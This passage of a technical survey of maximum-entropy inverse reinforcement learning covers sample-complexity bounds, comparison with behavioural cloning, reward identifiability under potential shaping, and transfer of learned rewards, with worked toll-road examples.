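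*Maximum entropy distribution estimation with generalized regularization* (Dudík and Schapire, 2006) covers both versions with one theory, in which each convex relaxation of the constraints corresponds to a convex penalty. *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization* (Dudík, Phillips and Schapire, 2007) gives the full account and applies it to mapping where species live. Ziebart and colleagues applied the idea to inverse reinforcement learning in 2008, with a larger tolerance for features whose averages are more uncertain.

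Penalties keep the weights finite but do not correct for luck. After the two winning gambles, the tolerance must exceed 0.4 for any finite weight to fit, because no policy averages more than 1. The squared penalty of 0.05θ² gives a payoff weight of about 4.0, nearly six times the 0.69 from the likelihood.

### Fitting without a model of the environment

Both passes use the transition probabilities, and the backward pass solves a complete planning problem in every round. Snoswell and colleagues needed about eight hours on a 24-core computer to fit one model to a city's road network. A robot arm whose joints can take any angle has infinitely many states, so the passes cannot go through them one by one.

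Importance sampling replaces both passes with a sample of trajectories. In a deterministic environment, the learner draws trajectories τ₁, τ₂, … from some convenient distribution q and estimates its averages as

μ ≈ Σ wᵢ f(τᵢ) / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(θ · f(τᵢ)) / q(τᵢ).

Suppose q gives each of the three toll routes equal probability, and a sample of thirty trips contains ten of each. With a toll weight of −0.40, trips on the three routes are weighted in the ratio 1 to 0.67 to 0.45, and the estimate is 0.74 tolls, the same as the two passes give. The next round can reuse the same thirty trips with new values of w, so the learner never has to plan.

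The drawback is that the sample must contain the trajectories the model favours. If the free route requires one particular turn at each of 20 two-way junctions, a driver who turns at random finds it about once in a million trips. Schofield, in *Fitting maximum entropy models on large sample spaces*, used the technique to fit models of whole sentences. It worked as long as the sampling distribution didn't under-represent any of the matched features too severely. Fitting hundreds of thousands of constraints took a few minutes on a 2006 computer.

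Relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning (Boularias et al., 2011) uses importance sampling to avoid needing the transition probabilities. The learner collects trajectories by following a known policy in the real environment. The transition probabilities appear in both the model and the sampling distribution, so they cancel in the ratio of the two.

This method is convenient, but it still overstates the probability of lucky outcomes, as the 2008 formula does, and its result depends on the baseline policy. A baseline that turns at random at both toll junctions takes the free route half the time, so the fitted toll weight is −0.23 instead of −0.64. Snoswell and colleagues propose dropping the baseline from the estimate, but warn that this may bias the fit towards short demonstrations.

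Guided cost learning, which Finn and colleagues introduced in 2016, improves the sampling policy during the fit. After each change to the reward, a few steps of reinforcement learning move the sampling policy towards the soft-optimal one, so that the sample contains more of the trajectories that matter. The importance weights correct for the remaining difference, so the policy need not be exactly optimal. Gleave and Toyer note that the method assumes a deterministic environment and needed several tricks to work, such as mixing in samples from an approximation of the expert's trajectories. They describe a later method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, that needs fewer tricks. It trains a classifier to tell the expert's actions from the learner's and uses no importance weights, but its main theoretical results also require a deterministic environment.

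## How many demonstrations are needed

Suppose a driver follows the maximum-entropy model exactly, with a toll weight of −0.64, and so pays 0.6 tolls per trip in the long run. Over 100 recorded trips, the driver pays 67 tolls. A learner who fits the model to these trips matches the observed average of 0.67, which is 0.07 too high. Matching it requires a weight of −0.52, which is off by 0.12. The fitted model then predicts that 51% of trips take the free route, instead of 55%. More trips shrink all three errors, but at different rates.

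### Averages, predictions and weights

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the error in the predictions. If P is the true distribution over trajectories and Q is the model's,

D(P, Q) = Σ P(τ) log(P(τ) / Q(τ)).

This divergence is the average extra log loss from predicting with Q when P is true, and it is zero only if the two are equal. The transition probabilities cancel again, so only the action probabilities matter. In the example the divergence is 0.004, using natural logarithms, so the fitted model gives the driver's trips about 0.4% less probability, on geometric average, than the true model does.

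A model can have a small error by one measure and a large error by another. For the driver who splits trips 40–60 between the free and one-toll routes, the fitted model can match the average perfectly, but its KL divergence from this driver is 0.30. A driver with a toll weight of −5 pays about one toll in 150 trips, so just over half of all samples of 100 trips contain no toll. For those samples, the fitted weight is minus infinity, although the predictions are wrong about fewer than 1% of trips. The KL divergence is also infinite, because the model gives zero probability to toll trips, which the driver does sometimes take. Bounds on the KL divergence therefore need a limit on the size of the weights.

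### The error in the average features

Ziebart and colleagues covered sampling error in a single sentence in 2008, by pointing to a standard argument. Suppose a feature's total on any trip lies in a range of width w. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the average over n independent trips misses the true mean by ε or more to 2 exp(−2nε²/w²). With k features, the probability that at least one of them misses by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

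ε = w √(log(2k/δ) / 2n).

With 100 trips, a range of 0 to 2 tolls and δ = 5%, the bound is 0.27 for one feature and 0.37 for 22 features with the same range. Halving the bound takes four times as many trips, but keeping it the same while going from one feature to 22 takes only 1.8 times as many. The bound is loose because it uses only the feature's range, and the actual 95% margin for the driver's average is about 0.15.

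The logarithm applies to the largest error among the features. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee needed the length of the whole list of errors, which can be √k times larger, so their 2004 bound on the number of trajectories has an extra factor of k:

n ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

Syed and Schapire removed this factor. If the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, the error in expected reward is no larger than the largest error in any feature. Their bound is

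n ≥ 2 / (ε′(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ),

where ε′ is at most ε/3. Take 22 features, γ = 0.9 and an error of 1 on a scale where the discounted return is at most 10. With δ = 5%, Abbeel and Ng's bound asks for about 29,800 trajectories and Syed and Schapire's for about 12,200. Because of the division by 3, the newer bound is smaller only when there are more than nine features. Syed and Schapire did not count it as an advantage of their algorithm, because after corresponding with Abbeel they believed the same analysis applied to the older one.

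These learners match features without an entropy bonus. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the guarantee to a learner with temperature β. If the true weights have length at most B, then with probability 1 − δ the performance gap is at most

β × (largest difference in entropy between two policies) + 2B [√(2v log(2/δ)/n) + 4M log(2/δ)/n],

where v is the total variance of the expert's feature totals and M is the greatest length those totals can have. The entropy term does not shrink with more data, so they suggest lowering β in proportion to 1/√n. The term is needed only when the limit B stops the learner from matching the averages. If the fitted weights lie strictly inside the limit, the averages match exactly and only sampling error remains.

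### A 1/n rate for the predictions

In May 2026 Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved a stronger result about the other two errors. They assume n independent trajectories of fixed length T, all from one expert policy, and a known environment that may have infinitely many states and actions. The reward is linear, with a weight vector of length at most B, and the temperature is positive. The expert need not be soft-optimal for any weights. The target θ* is the weight vector the learner would choose with unlimited data, which is the expert's own if the model is right.

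They also assume that the loss curves upwards in every direction at θ*. Let C be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at θ*, and let λ be the smallest curvature there in any direction. If some directions are flat, the analysis can leave them out. Unlike an earlier result of theirs on recovering weights, this analysis doesn't require the expert to visit every state.

Their Theorem 4.4 concerns the quantity

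e = d* log(1/δ) / n + M² log²(1/δ) / (λn²),

where d* is a constant called the effective dimension. If n is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ and up to constant factors,

(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ C (θ̂ − θ*) ≤ e

D(expert, learner) ≤ D(expert, best model) + e/β.

With a single feature, the left-hand side of the first line is the curvature of the loss times the squared error in the weight. An error in a direction where the loss is nearly flat therefore adds little, which is reasonable because it hardly changes the predictions. The second line separates the error due to limited data from the error of the best available model, which more data cannot reduce. For the driver who splits trips 40–60, the best model's error is 0.30.

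The proof uses the fact that sampling error affects the loss only through the recorded averages. Let Δ be the recorded average minus the true one. The learner minimises the unlimited-data loss minus θ · Δ, so the minimum moves to the point where the unlimited-data loss has slope Δ. If the curvature were a constant C, the weight would move by Δ/C and the unlimited-data loss would rise by Δ²/(2C). For the driver with 67 tolls, these formulas give 0.07/0.55 ≈ 0.13 and 0.07²/(2 × 0.55) ≈ 0.0045, close to the exact values of 0.12 and 0.004.

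Since Δ shrinks like 1/√n, its square shrinks like 1/n. A cruder argument, in which we multiply Δ by the largest permitted weight instead of the actual error in the weight, gives a rate of only 1/√n.

The real curvature depends on θ, so we have to show that it changes slowly. With a temperature of 1, the curvature in the toll example is the average of Z², where Z is a trip's number of tolls minus the model's average. The curvature changes at a rate equal to the average of Z³. If Z is always between −A and A, this rate is at most A times the curvature. A step of length s therefore changes the curvature by a factor of at most exp(As), or exp(As/β) at other temperatures. Statisticians call this property pseudo-self-concordance. With A = 2, the bound limits the change in curvature between −0.64 and −0.52 to less than 30%. The actual change is a 7% rise, from 0.55 to 0.59.

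Part of the improvement comes from the theorem's use of KL divergence, which behaves like a squared error. The error in the weights themselves still shrinks like 1/√n.

### The effective dimension

For large n, classical statistics gives the average size of the errors:

average of (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ C (θ̂ − θ*) ≈ d*/n

average excess KL divergence ≈ d*/(2βn).

The effective dimension d* is the trace of GC⁻¹, where G is the covariance matrix of the expert's feature totals and C is the curvature matrix. With one feature, d* is the variance of those totals divided by the curvature. For a driver who follows the model, the variance and the curvature are both 0.55, so d* = 1. After n trips, the standard error of the estimated weight, its typical distance from the true value, is then 1/√(0.55n), which is 0.135 for 100 trips and 0.0135 for 10,000.

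If the model is right and the environment is deterministic, d* = βk for k features, and the excess KL divergence is about k/(2n). Ziebart and colleagues fitted 22 weights to about 1,850 taxi trips, which gives 22/(2 × 1,850) ≈ 0.006, so sampling error would lower the average probability of a trip by about 0.6%. Using 22 probably overstates the error slightly, because the miles by road type, by speed and by number of lanes all add up to the same total, which leaves 20 free weights. Treating the trips as independent understates it, because they came from 25 drivers, and trips by the same driver tend to resemble each other and so carry less information.

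Chance in the environment raises the effective dimension, d*. In the example of the safe payoff and the gamble, the variance of 2.33 and the curvature of 0.42 give d* ≈ 5.5. After 100 choices, the weight fitted to the average payoff has a standard error of 0.36. Maximum likelihood uses only the choices, so its effective dimension is 1 and its standard error is 0.15. Fitting to the average payoff therefore needs about 5.5 times as many demonstrations to reach the same precision.

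A low effective dimension is not evidence that the model is right. For the driver who splits trips 40–60, the variance is 0.24, so d* is only 0.44. The weight settles near −0.64 faster than it would for a driver who fits the model, but the predictions remain wrong.

### How large n has to be

Theorem 4.4 applies once n exceeds a constant times

(A log(1/δ) / βλ) × max(A d*/β, M).

In general, A limits how far the agent's choices along one trajectory can move its expected feature totals from the policy's average. A is at most 2M in a deterministic environment and at most 2TM when outcomes are random, so with random outcomes the minimum sample can grow with the square of the task's length.

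With the constants in the proof, the toll example needs about 540 trips for δ = 5%. At 1,000 trips, the theorem guarantees an excess KL divergence of at most 0.028, while the large-sample approximation gives a 95% limit of 0.0019. The theorem shows how the error depends on n and the number of features, but it is a poor guide to how many trips to record.

The condition is much harder to meet when the expert is very consistent. For the driver with a toll weight of −5, the curvature is 0.0068 and the minimum is about 43,000 trips. Rarely taken options provide a lot of information about the weight, and a smaller sample may include none of them. Similarly, the taxi estimate of 0.006 holds only if 1,850 trips are enough for the least-determined combination of the 22 features.

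Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a version that requires no minimum sample size, but its bound on excess KL divergence is larger by a factor of up to 1 + 2AB/β, which equals 5 if the toll weight lies between −1 and 1.

### A limit for every method

A better algorithm could not improve on the 1/n rate. Theorem 4.5 starts from any weights at which the loss curves in every direction, and places the expert's true weights somewhere in a neighbourhood of them, however small. For every method of estimation and all sufficiently large n, some true weights in that neighbourhood give at least an even chance that

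(θ̂ − θ)ᵀ C (θ̂ − θ) ≥ cβk/n,

where C is now the curvature at the true weights and c is a fixed constant. The proof packs at least 8ᵏ candidate weight vectors into the neighbourhood, so close together that n trajectories carry too little information to tell them apart. An estimator that beat the bound could tell them apart.

When the model is correct and the environment is deterministic, d* = βk, so the upper and lower bounds depend on n, k and β in the same way, up to logarithmic factors. Their numerical values still differ, because the constant c in the proof is about 0.00014.

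With random outcomes the bounds separate, because d* exceeds βk. In the gambling example the upper bound has 5.5 where the lower bound has 1. Maximum likelihood should close this gap, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a bound for it of order k/n, up to a logarithm, that needs no minimum sample. It uses a different distance, the squared Hellinger distance:

Σ (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))²

This is never larger than the KL divergence and never exceeds 2, even if the model assigns zero probability to something the expert does. The difficulty is computational, because the likelihood may not be convex in random environments.

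### Comparison with behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning does not always need more demonstrations than inverse reinforcement learning, even though it uses no model of the environment. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the number it needs depends on how many policies the learner has to consider. If there are N candidates, including the expert's, and the learner picks the one that makes the recorded actions most probable, then with probability 1 − δ the squared Hellinger distance is at most 2 log(N/δ)/n. For policies of the form π(a | s) ∝ exp(θ · f(s, a)) with k features, the bound is of order k/n up to logarithms, the same rate as for a linear reward with k features.

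Which method needs less data therefore depends on whether the expert's reward or the expert's policy has the simpler description. In Pittsburgh, if cloning considers every policy that assigns one of three turns to each of 300,000 road segments, there are 3 to the power of 300,000 candidates. With fewer than about 330,000 trips, the bound is then above 2, the largest possible distance, so it guarantees nothing. This does not prove that cloning needs that many trips, but a reward with 22 weights is a far simpler description than such a policy.

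In the toll example, either method can be more accurate with a single parameter, depending on the driver. Suppose a driver pays the toll with probability 30% at each of the two junctions, regardless of what comes later. A cloned policy with one toll feature represents this driver exactly. The maximum-entropy model assumes a driver who looks ahead, so its best fit leaves a KL divergence of 0.002. Sampling error after n trips is about 1/(2n) for both methods, so the misfit exceeds it after about 250 trips, and cloning is then clearly better. The driver with a toll weight of −0.64, by contrast, looks ahead and pays 45% of the time at the first junction and 35% at the second. The one-parameter cloned policy has to use 41% at both, which leaves a divergence of 0.0065, equal to the sampling error at about 75 trips.

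Foster and colleagues' results qualify Swamy's analysis, in which the worst-case loss of cloning grows with the square of the task's length. For a deterministic expert, they prove that the performance gap is at most 8R log(2N/δ)/n, where R is the range of the total reward. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, R grows only in proportion to the length. The bound still grows quadratically if the policy has separate parameters for every step, because log N then grows with the length too. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap did not grow with the length once they rescaled the rewards. It did grow in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences need a more complex policy.

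The 1/n rate for the distribution does not carry over to reward when the expert randomises, as every expert in the maximum-entropy model does. Foster and colleagues bound the gap in reward by a term of order √(σ² log N/n) plus a smaller term, where σ² measures how much the expert's own random choices affect the reward. They also prove that no imitation method can improve on √(σ²/n) in general, even one that can query the expert during learning. If each toll reduces the driver's reward by 1, σ² is 0.55, and after 100 trips √(σ²/n) is 0.074, which is also the standard error of the average number of tolls. Halving this value takes four times as many trips with either method.

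Inverse reinforcement learning has a further advantage if the reward that matters is linear in the known features, because the learner then needs only accurate feature averages. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour contrast this with a 2025 result by Simchowitz and colleagues on continuous actions, such as the forces in a robot's joints. In that setting, methods that don't use the environment and return smooth policies with a fixed amount of noise can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task. A learner that matches feature averages in a known environment avoids this if it estimates those averages well.

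### Rewards outside the linear class

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (December 2025) drops the assumption that the reward is linear. The learner works from one long recording of N decisions instead of separate trips. It first estimates the expert's policy by penalised maximum likelihood, then takes β log π̂(a | s), the temperature times the estimated log-probability of each action, as a provisional reward. Many rewards explain the same policy, so the learner uses least squares to convert the provisional reward into a standard choice among them.

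Suppose a class of policies with D parameters contains the expert's policy, and every policy in the class gives every action at least some minimum probability. Then the KL divergence per decision and the squared error in the reward both shrink in proportion to Dt/N, up to logarithmic factors, where t is the mixing time, roughly the number of steps before the current state no longer depends on the starting state. The reward error is averaged over the states and actions that the expert visits, so the bound gives little assurance about the others.

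This is still a 1/N rate, but it requires a finite list of parameters. Suppose instead that a state consists of p continuous measurements, and that the learner knows only that the soft-optimal action values Q vary smoothly with them, with about m derivatives. Using neural networks that grow with the data, the squared error shrinks like

N^(−2m/(2m + p)).

With m = 2, halving the squared error takes 2.8 times as much data when each state has two measurements and 11 times as much when it has ten. A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on this dependence on N by more than logarithmic factors, even if the choice among equivalent rewards is specified in advance. For a linear reward with a fixed list of correct features, halving the squared error takes twice as much data, however many measurements describe the state.

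## Whether the expert's own reward is recovered

A given reward and temperature have exactly one soft-optimal policy, but many rewards share the same soft-optimal policy. Even unlimited demonstrations, which would reveal the expert's policy exactly, might therefore not determine the expert's reward. A reward is identifiable if no other reward in the class the learner considers is compatible with the expert's behaviour, so identifiability depends heavily on that class.

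### Rewards that share a policy

Start with an unrestricted reward, a table with a separate entry r(s, a) for every state and action. With temperature β, the soft Bellman recursion gives

β log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − V(s).

Solving for the reward gives

r(s, a) = β log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

The learner can infer π from the demonstrations and knows P and γ, but cannot determine V. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proved that V can be any function of the state. For any V, the second equation gives an r for which the value of each action is β log π(a | s) + V(s). Because the probabilities sum to 1, the log-sum-exp of these values is V(s), so V solves the recursion for this r. When γ is below 1, the recursion has only one solution, so π is the soft-optimal policy for r.

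Two rewards with the same soft-optimal policy therefore differ by a function of the form

v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

Adding such a function to a reward is called potential shaping, after work by Ng, Harada and Russell in 1999. At each step, the function adds v for the state the agent leaves and subtracts γv for the state it enters. On average, the amount subtracted at one step cancels the amount added at the next, so only v(s₀) remains, and it is the same for every policy.

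With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward table has 40 entries. The policy's four probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy fixes three numbers per state, or 30 in all. That leaves 10 degrees of freedom, one for each state's value V. One of these adds the same constant to every entry, which never changes the policy in an infinite-horizon discounted problem. The other nine can change the policy when someone uses the reward in a different environment.

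The table below compares four rewards for the driver with a toll weight of −0.64, whose toll road leads to a second junction with a free exit and a toll exit. All four predict this driver's present choices perfectly. The last column shows what each predicts if engineers remove the second junction so that the toll road leads straight to work.

| Reward | Free road | Toll road | Free exit | Toll exit | Predicted use of the rebuilt toll road |
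|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The driver's own | 0 | −0.64 | 0 | −0.64 | 35% |
| First toll charged at the exits | 0 | 0 | −0.64 | −1.28 | 50% |
| V = 0 in every state | −0.59 | −0.81 | −0.42 | −1.06 | 45% |
| Least squares | 0.25 | −0.31 | −0.09 | −0.73 | 36% |

Each entry in the third row is the log-probability of the action. These entries describe a myopic driver, who never looks past the next turn. In the maximum-entropy model on a road network without discounting, the fitted toll weight gives the first row, and the modelled driver does look ahead. Cao and colleagues' remark that many inverse methods tacitly assume a myopic agent is therefore too strong for this case.

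The last row applies the rule from *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* to this network. Among the compatible rewards, the rule selects the one with the smallest average squared entry, weighting each action by how often the expert takes it. That reward's prediction happens to be close to the driver's true 35%. But the paper describes the rule as only a convention for choosing a "canonical representative", and the rule gives no reason to think that the driver's own reward is the smallest.

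### Restrictions that remove the freedom

A restriction on the reward helps if potential shaping would violate it. Suppose the reward depends on the state but not on the action. For two actions a and b in the same state, the recursion then gives

β log(π(a | s) / π(b | s)) = γ Σ [P(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, b)] V(s′).

If the reward does not depend on the action, the policy determines the differences in V between states that the agent can choose between. In a deterministic environment, Cao and colleagues show that such a reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when a chain of these choices links all the states. The condition fails for a worker who alternates between day and night shifts. Adding c to the reward of every day state and subtracting c/γ from that of every night state changes none of the worker's choices. There may also be no action-independent reward that fits the expert's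 behaviour.

A deadline also helps identify the reward, if the reward is the same at every step and the learner knows the reward at the end. The agent's policy changes as the deadline approaches, and these changes carry information about V. In a deterministic environment where the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every other state in at most d moves, d + 1 steps are enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

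A linear reward is a much tighter restriction. The weights θ and θ + ξ produce the same behaviour only if the reward ξ · f is potential shaping on the states the agent can reach. In Pittsburgh, an unrestricted table would have 900,000 entries, and potential shaping could change it in about 300,000 directions. The 22 features span at most 22 directions, so if they were chosen at random, their span would almost certainly contain no shaping direction. But designers choose features deliberately, and a feature that looks sensible can be a shaping reward.

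Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an exact test in their 2026 paper, based on the curvature matrix C, the Hessian of the min-max loss. A direction ξ leaves every trajectory probability unchanged exactly when Cξ = 0. They also write the matrix as

C = (1/β) × the sum over time steps of E[AₜAₜᵀ],

where Aₜ lists the advantage of the chosen action for each feature. The advantage is the expected total of the feature from this step on, given the action, minus the expected total before the choice. A direction is free if no choice ever changes the expected total of ξ · f.

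On reaching the first junction, the toll driver expects to pay 0.60 tolls. Taking the free road changes this to 0 and taking the toll road changes it to 1.35, so the advantages are −0.60 and 0.75. At the second junction they are −0.35 and 0.65. The average squared advantages at the two junctions are 0.45 and 0.10, which sum to 0.55, the same curvature as before. The toll weight is identifiable because this curvature is positive.

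Now compare two ways of adding a second feature:

| Features | Totals on the three routes | Curvature matrix | Identifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toll on the road; toll at the exit | (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) | 0.25, 0.09 / 0.09, 0.13 | Yes |
| Tolls; miles of progress towards work | (0, 5), (1, 5), (2, 5) | 0.55, 0 / 0, 0 | No |

In the second row, work is 5 miles from the first junction and 2 miles from the second. The free road gives 5 miles of progress, the toll road gives 3, and each exit gives 2. Every route gives 5 miles of progress, so the weight on progress can be anything. Checking the features road by road for redundancy would miss this problem, because neither feature is a multiple of the other.

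The free directions are the same at every θ. Soft-optimal policies give every action some probability, so they all reach the same states, and a shaping reward adds the same expected total under each of them. A designer with a model of the environment can therefore compute C at θ = 0 and test the features before recording any trips. The designer can also use this test to find features that never occur, such as ferry crossings in a city without ferries.

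If C has no free direction, one expert in one environment is enough to identify the weights, and the only remaining error comes from estimating them from a finite sample. This depends on the reward being linear, because one expert in one environment would not be enough to identify an unrestricted table of rewards.

### Experts in two environments

If the reward is not restricted, the learner can look for people who have the same reward in different circumstances. Suppose the learner also observes the toll driver after the road is rebuilt. The driver then takes that road on 35% of trips, which rules out the other three rewards in the table. The learner still can't determine whether both roads at the first junction carry an equal bonus, because every trip collects it, but this is the only remaining ambiguity.

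In general, any remaining ambiguity must be potential shaping in both environments at once. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments identify the reward up to a constant if they share no shaping rewards except constants. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into a calculation. Let M₁ be the matrix that converts a function v into its shaping reward in the first environment, and M₂ the same for the second. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

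rank [M₁ M₂] = 2|S| − 1.

With 10 states and 4 actions, the combined matrix has 40 rows and 20 columns, and its rank must be 19 to pass the test. The rank can't be 20 because constant rewards are shaping rewards in both environments. On a 100-cell grid, two experts who faced different amounts of random movement passed the test, and Rolland and colleagues recovered the reward up to a constant. Two experts in the same environment with different discount factors also passed.

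Some environments fail the test no matter how many experts there are. Suppose part of the state, such as the weather, evolves regardless of what anyone does. A bonus for sunny days then changes nobody's choices, because those choices don't affect the weather. Rolland and colleagues prove that any such exogenous variable makes an unrestricted reward unidentifiable, even if the weather follows different patterns in different places.

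The test extends to linear rewards by adding the features. Let F be the matrix with one row for each state and action and one column for each of the k features, none of them redundant. The test uses the matrix with block rows (M₁, M₂, 0) and (M₁, 0, F). The weights can be identified from the two experts if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| + k. If some weighting of the features gives a constant reward, the required rank is 2|S| + k − 1, and the reward is then identifiable up to a constant.

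They tried both tests on a model of a firm that decides how much to invest each year. The state combines 20 levels of capital with 20 levels of exogenous productivity. Two firms faced different amounts of variation in productivity. For an unrestricted reward, the rank was 552, below the required 799. With three features (output, capital after depreciation, and investment), the rank was 803, which equals 2 × 400 + 3, and they recovered the true weights of 1, 1 and −1.

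The model's equations cast doubt on this result. Next year's capital is this year's capital after depreciation plus investment, so if v is proportional to capital, its shaping reward is a weighted sum of the second and third features. With depreciation of 10% and γ = 0.9, for example, the weights (1, 1.21, −1.90) produce the same policy as (1, 1, −1), however much productivity varies. A rank of 803 is possible only because of rounding error or because the computer version allows just 20 levels of capital, so next year's capital cannot always obey the equation. Identification that depends on the spacing of a grid would be of little use for studying real firms.

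### Using the reward under new dynamics

On the four routes to the airport, the weights (−1.10, −2.00, −0.20) and (0.90, 1.00, 0.80) predict the same traffic. Suppose a new link opens a fifth route, with 8 motorway miles, 2 street miles and no toll. The first set of weights predicts that 88% of trips will use it and the second predicts 5%. The records from before the link opened cannot show which is right.

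If the weights are identifiable, the learned reward can be used in any environment with the same features. An error of length e in the weights reduces expected reward plus entropy bonus by at most 2Me, where M is the maximum length of the feature totals in that environment. In the sample with 67 tolls in 100 trips, the toll weight was off by 0.12. In any network with at most two tolls per trip, the average numbers of tolls under any two policies differ by at most 2, so the loss is at most 0.24.

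A reward does not always have to be fully identified to be useful in a new environment. A free direction is harmless if it is also potential shaping there. Rolland and colleagues give a rank test for this, which in effect checks whether observing another expert in the new environment would narrow down the reward. In a grid where wind pushes the agent, the reward is never identifiable because the wind is exogenous, but they still found the optimal policy for a new wind pattern using a reward learned from four experts, each observed under a different pattern.

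These tests assume that the learner knows each expert's policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how wrong the recovered reward can be when it does not. In their example, an agent moves between two states and gets a higher reward in state 1. In the first environment, its actions have no effect. In the second, one action in state 0 raises the probability of staying there by a small amount b. The rank test passes for any b above zero, so exact knowledge of the two policies would identify the reward up to a constant.

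If b is 0.01, an agent rewarded for being in state 1 takes that action 49.8% of the time, and one penalized for being there takes it 50.2% of the time. Telling them apart would take roughly 50,000 observed choices. With less data, a learner could easily return the expert's reward with its sign reversed. In a third environment, where the agent can choose whether to leave state 1, an agent with the reversed reward would leave 64% of the time, whereas the expert would leave 34%.

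The 2024 paper therefore requires only approximate transfer. A learned reward is ε-transferable to a set of environments if, in each of them, its soft-optimal policy comes within ε of the best possible result under the expert's reward, including the entropy bonus. The paper measures how much two environments differ by the principal angles between their spaces of shaping rewards. The rank test checks only whether these spaces share a direction other than the constants. If a principal angle is small but not zero, they nearly share another direction, and a small error in the estimated policies can become a large error in the reward.

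Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward learned from two experts transfers to any dynamics if the experts' environments are different enough and both experts are close enough to optimal under that reward. With a single expert, they guarantee transfer only to small changes in the dynamics. A small change alters the shaping rewards only slightly, so an error that was harmless in the old environment remains nearly harmless in the new one. This limit is necessary when the reward is unrestricted, because a single expert always leaves one direction per state undetermined.

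### Choosing a reward from the feasible set

Sometimes there is no second expert and no credible restriction on the reward. The learner then has a feasible set, which contains every reward compatible with the behaviour, and still has to act in the new environment. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort the existing methods into three kinds:

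- Best-case methods pick any feasible reward and hope that it is the expert's.
- Worst-case methods pick the policy whose greatest possible loss over the feasible set is smallest. This can be overly cautious and is generally hard to compute.
- Average-case methods pick the policy with the smallest average loss.

An average needs a prior over the rewards. Ramachandran and Amir proposed treating all reward tables with entries between −1 and 1 as equally plausible, but Lazzati and Metelli show that this prior favours some policies. In the toll network, the toll road is optimal for 64% of such tables, because it leads to a second choice and the better of two random exits usually has a positive reward. Before any observation, each of the two deterministic policies that use the toll road therefore has a probability of 32%, and each of the two that avoid it has 18%.

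Lazzati and Metelli replace this prior with one under which the expert is equally likely to demonstrate any policy. As in Ramachandran and Amir's method, the policy with the smallest average loss is the optimal one for the average reward. Here, the average reward is the centroid of the part of the feasible set that the prior allows. They derive a formula for this centroid under three models of the expert, including the soft-optimal one, and give an algorithm that estimates it from demonstrations alone.

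In the airport example, suppose the prior allows only the weights on the line segment between (−1.10, −2.00, −0.20) and (0.90, 1.00, 0.80), all equally plausible. The centroid is (−0.10, −0.50, 0.30), which gives the new route a reward of −1.8 and the motorway −1.7. The planner therefore narrowly keeps to the motorway, a reasonable hedge between two opposite predictions. But the centroid depends on where the segment ends, which traffic records cannot determine. The prior is also an odd description of people because it depends on the environment in which the expert acted, and a driver's dislike of tolls presumably does not depend on how many junctions follow the toll road.

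Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, define the feasible set without assuming a soft-optimal expert. Someone has to state a limit on how far each demonstrator's expected reward falls short of the best possible, and the learner keeps only the rewards that satisfy every limit. Adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set, and if the limits are correct, the set always contains the true reward. With enough varied demonstrators, the set can approach the one that an optimal expert would give, even if none of them is close to optimal.

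Suppose a driver averages 0.6 tolls per trip and has a toll weight of −1, 0 or 1. The driver's shortfall would then be 0.6, 0 or 1.4 respectively. Setting a limit of 1 on the shortfall rules out a weight of 1, which would mean the driver enjoys tolls, but no limit can rule out a weight of 0, which would mean the driver is indifferent to them. Kim and colleagues therefore still need a way to choose among the rewards that remain, and they use an idea related to the centroid.

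## Why the guarantees are limited to linear rewards

Almost every result so far assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. Anahtarci and colleagues give the usual reason, that assuming some structure on the possible rewards keeps the problem manageable. The proofs use linearity in different ways, and some need less than full linearity.

### Where the proofs use linearity

The performance guarantee requires the average reward to depend only on the average features. In a deterministic network, this holds if and only if the reward of every route is θ · f(τ) plus the same constant. For any other reward, one can shift trips between routes so that every feature average stays the same while the average reward changes. The constant allows for potential shaping, which adds the same amount to every route.

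The derivation assigns one Lagrange multiplier to each matched feature average, and that multiplier becomes the feature's weight in the reward. The derivation can therefore produce only rewards that are linear in the features. It does not cover neural-network rewards, because a network's internal weights are not the multipliers for any set of averages.

The convexity argument applies to the reward table itself, so the min-max loss is convex in θ whenever the table depends linearly on θ. If the reward is a curved function of θ, the second derivative of the loss gains an extra term,

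E_learner[∂²R/∂θ²] − E_recorded[∂²R/∂θ²],

which can be negative and large enough to outweigh the rest.

A model that Rusu and colleagues use for comparison shows that convexity can survive where the performance guarantee does not. Its reward at each state is −½‖f(s) − θ‖², so θ describes the features of an ideal state. Multiplied out, this is

θ · f(s) − ½‖f(s)‖² − ½‖θ‖².

If all trajectories have the same number of steps, the last term is the same for all of them and cancels, so the loss is convex in θ. But the fit matches only the averages of f, while the reward also depends on the average of ‖f‖², which the learner can get wrong.

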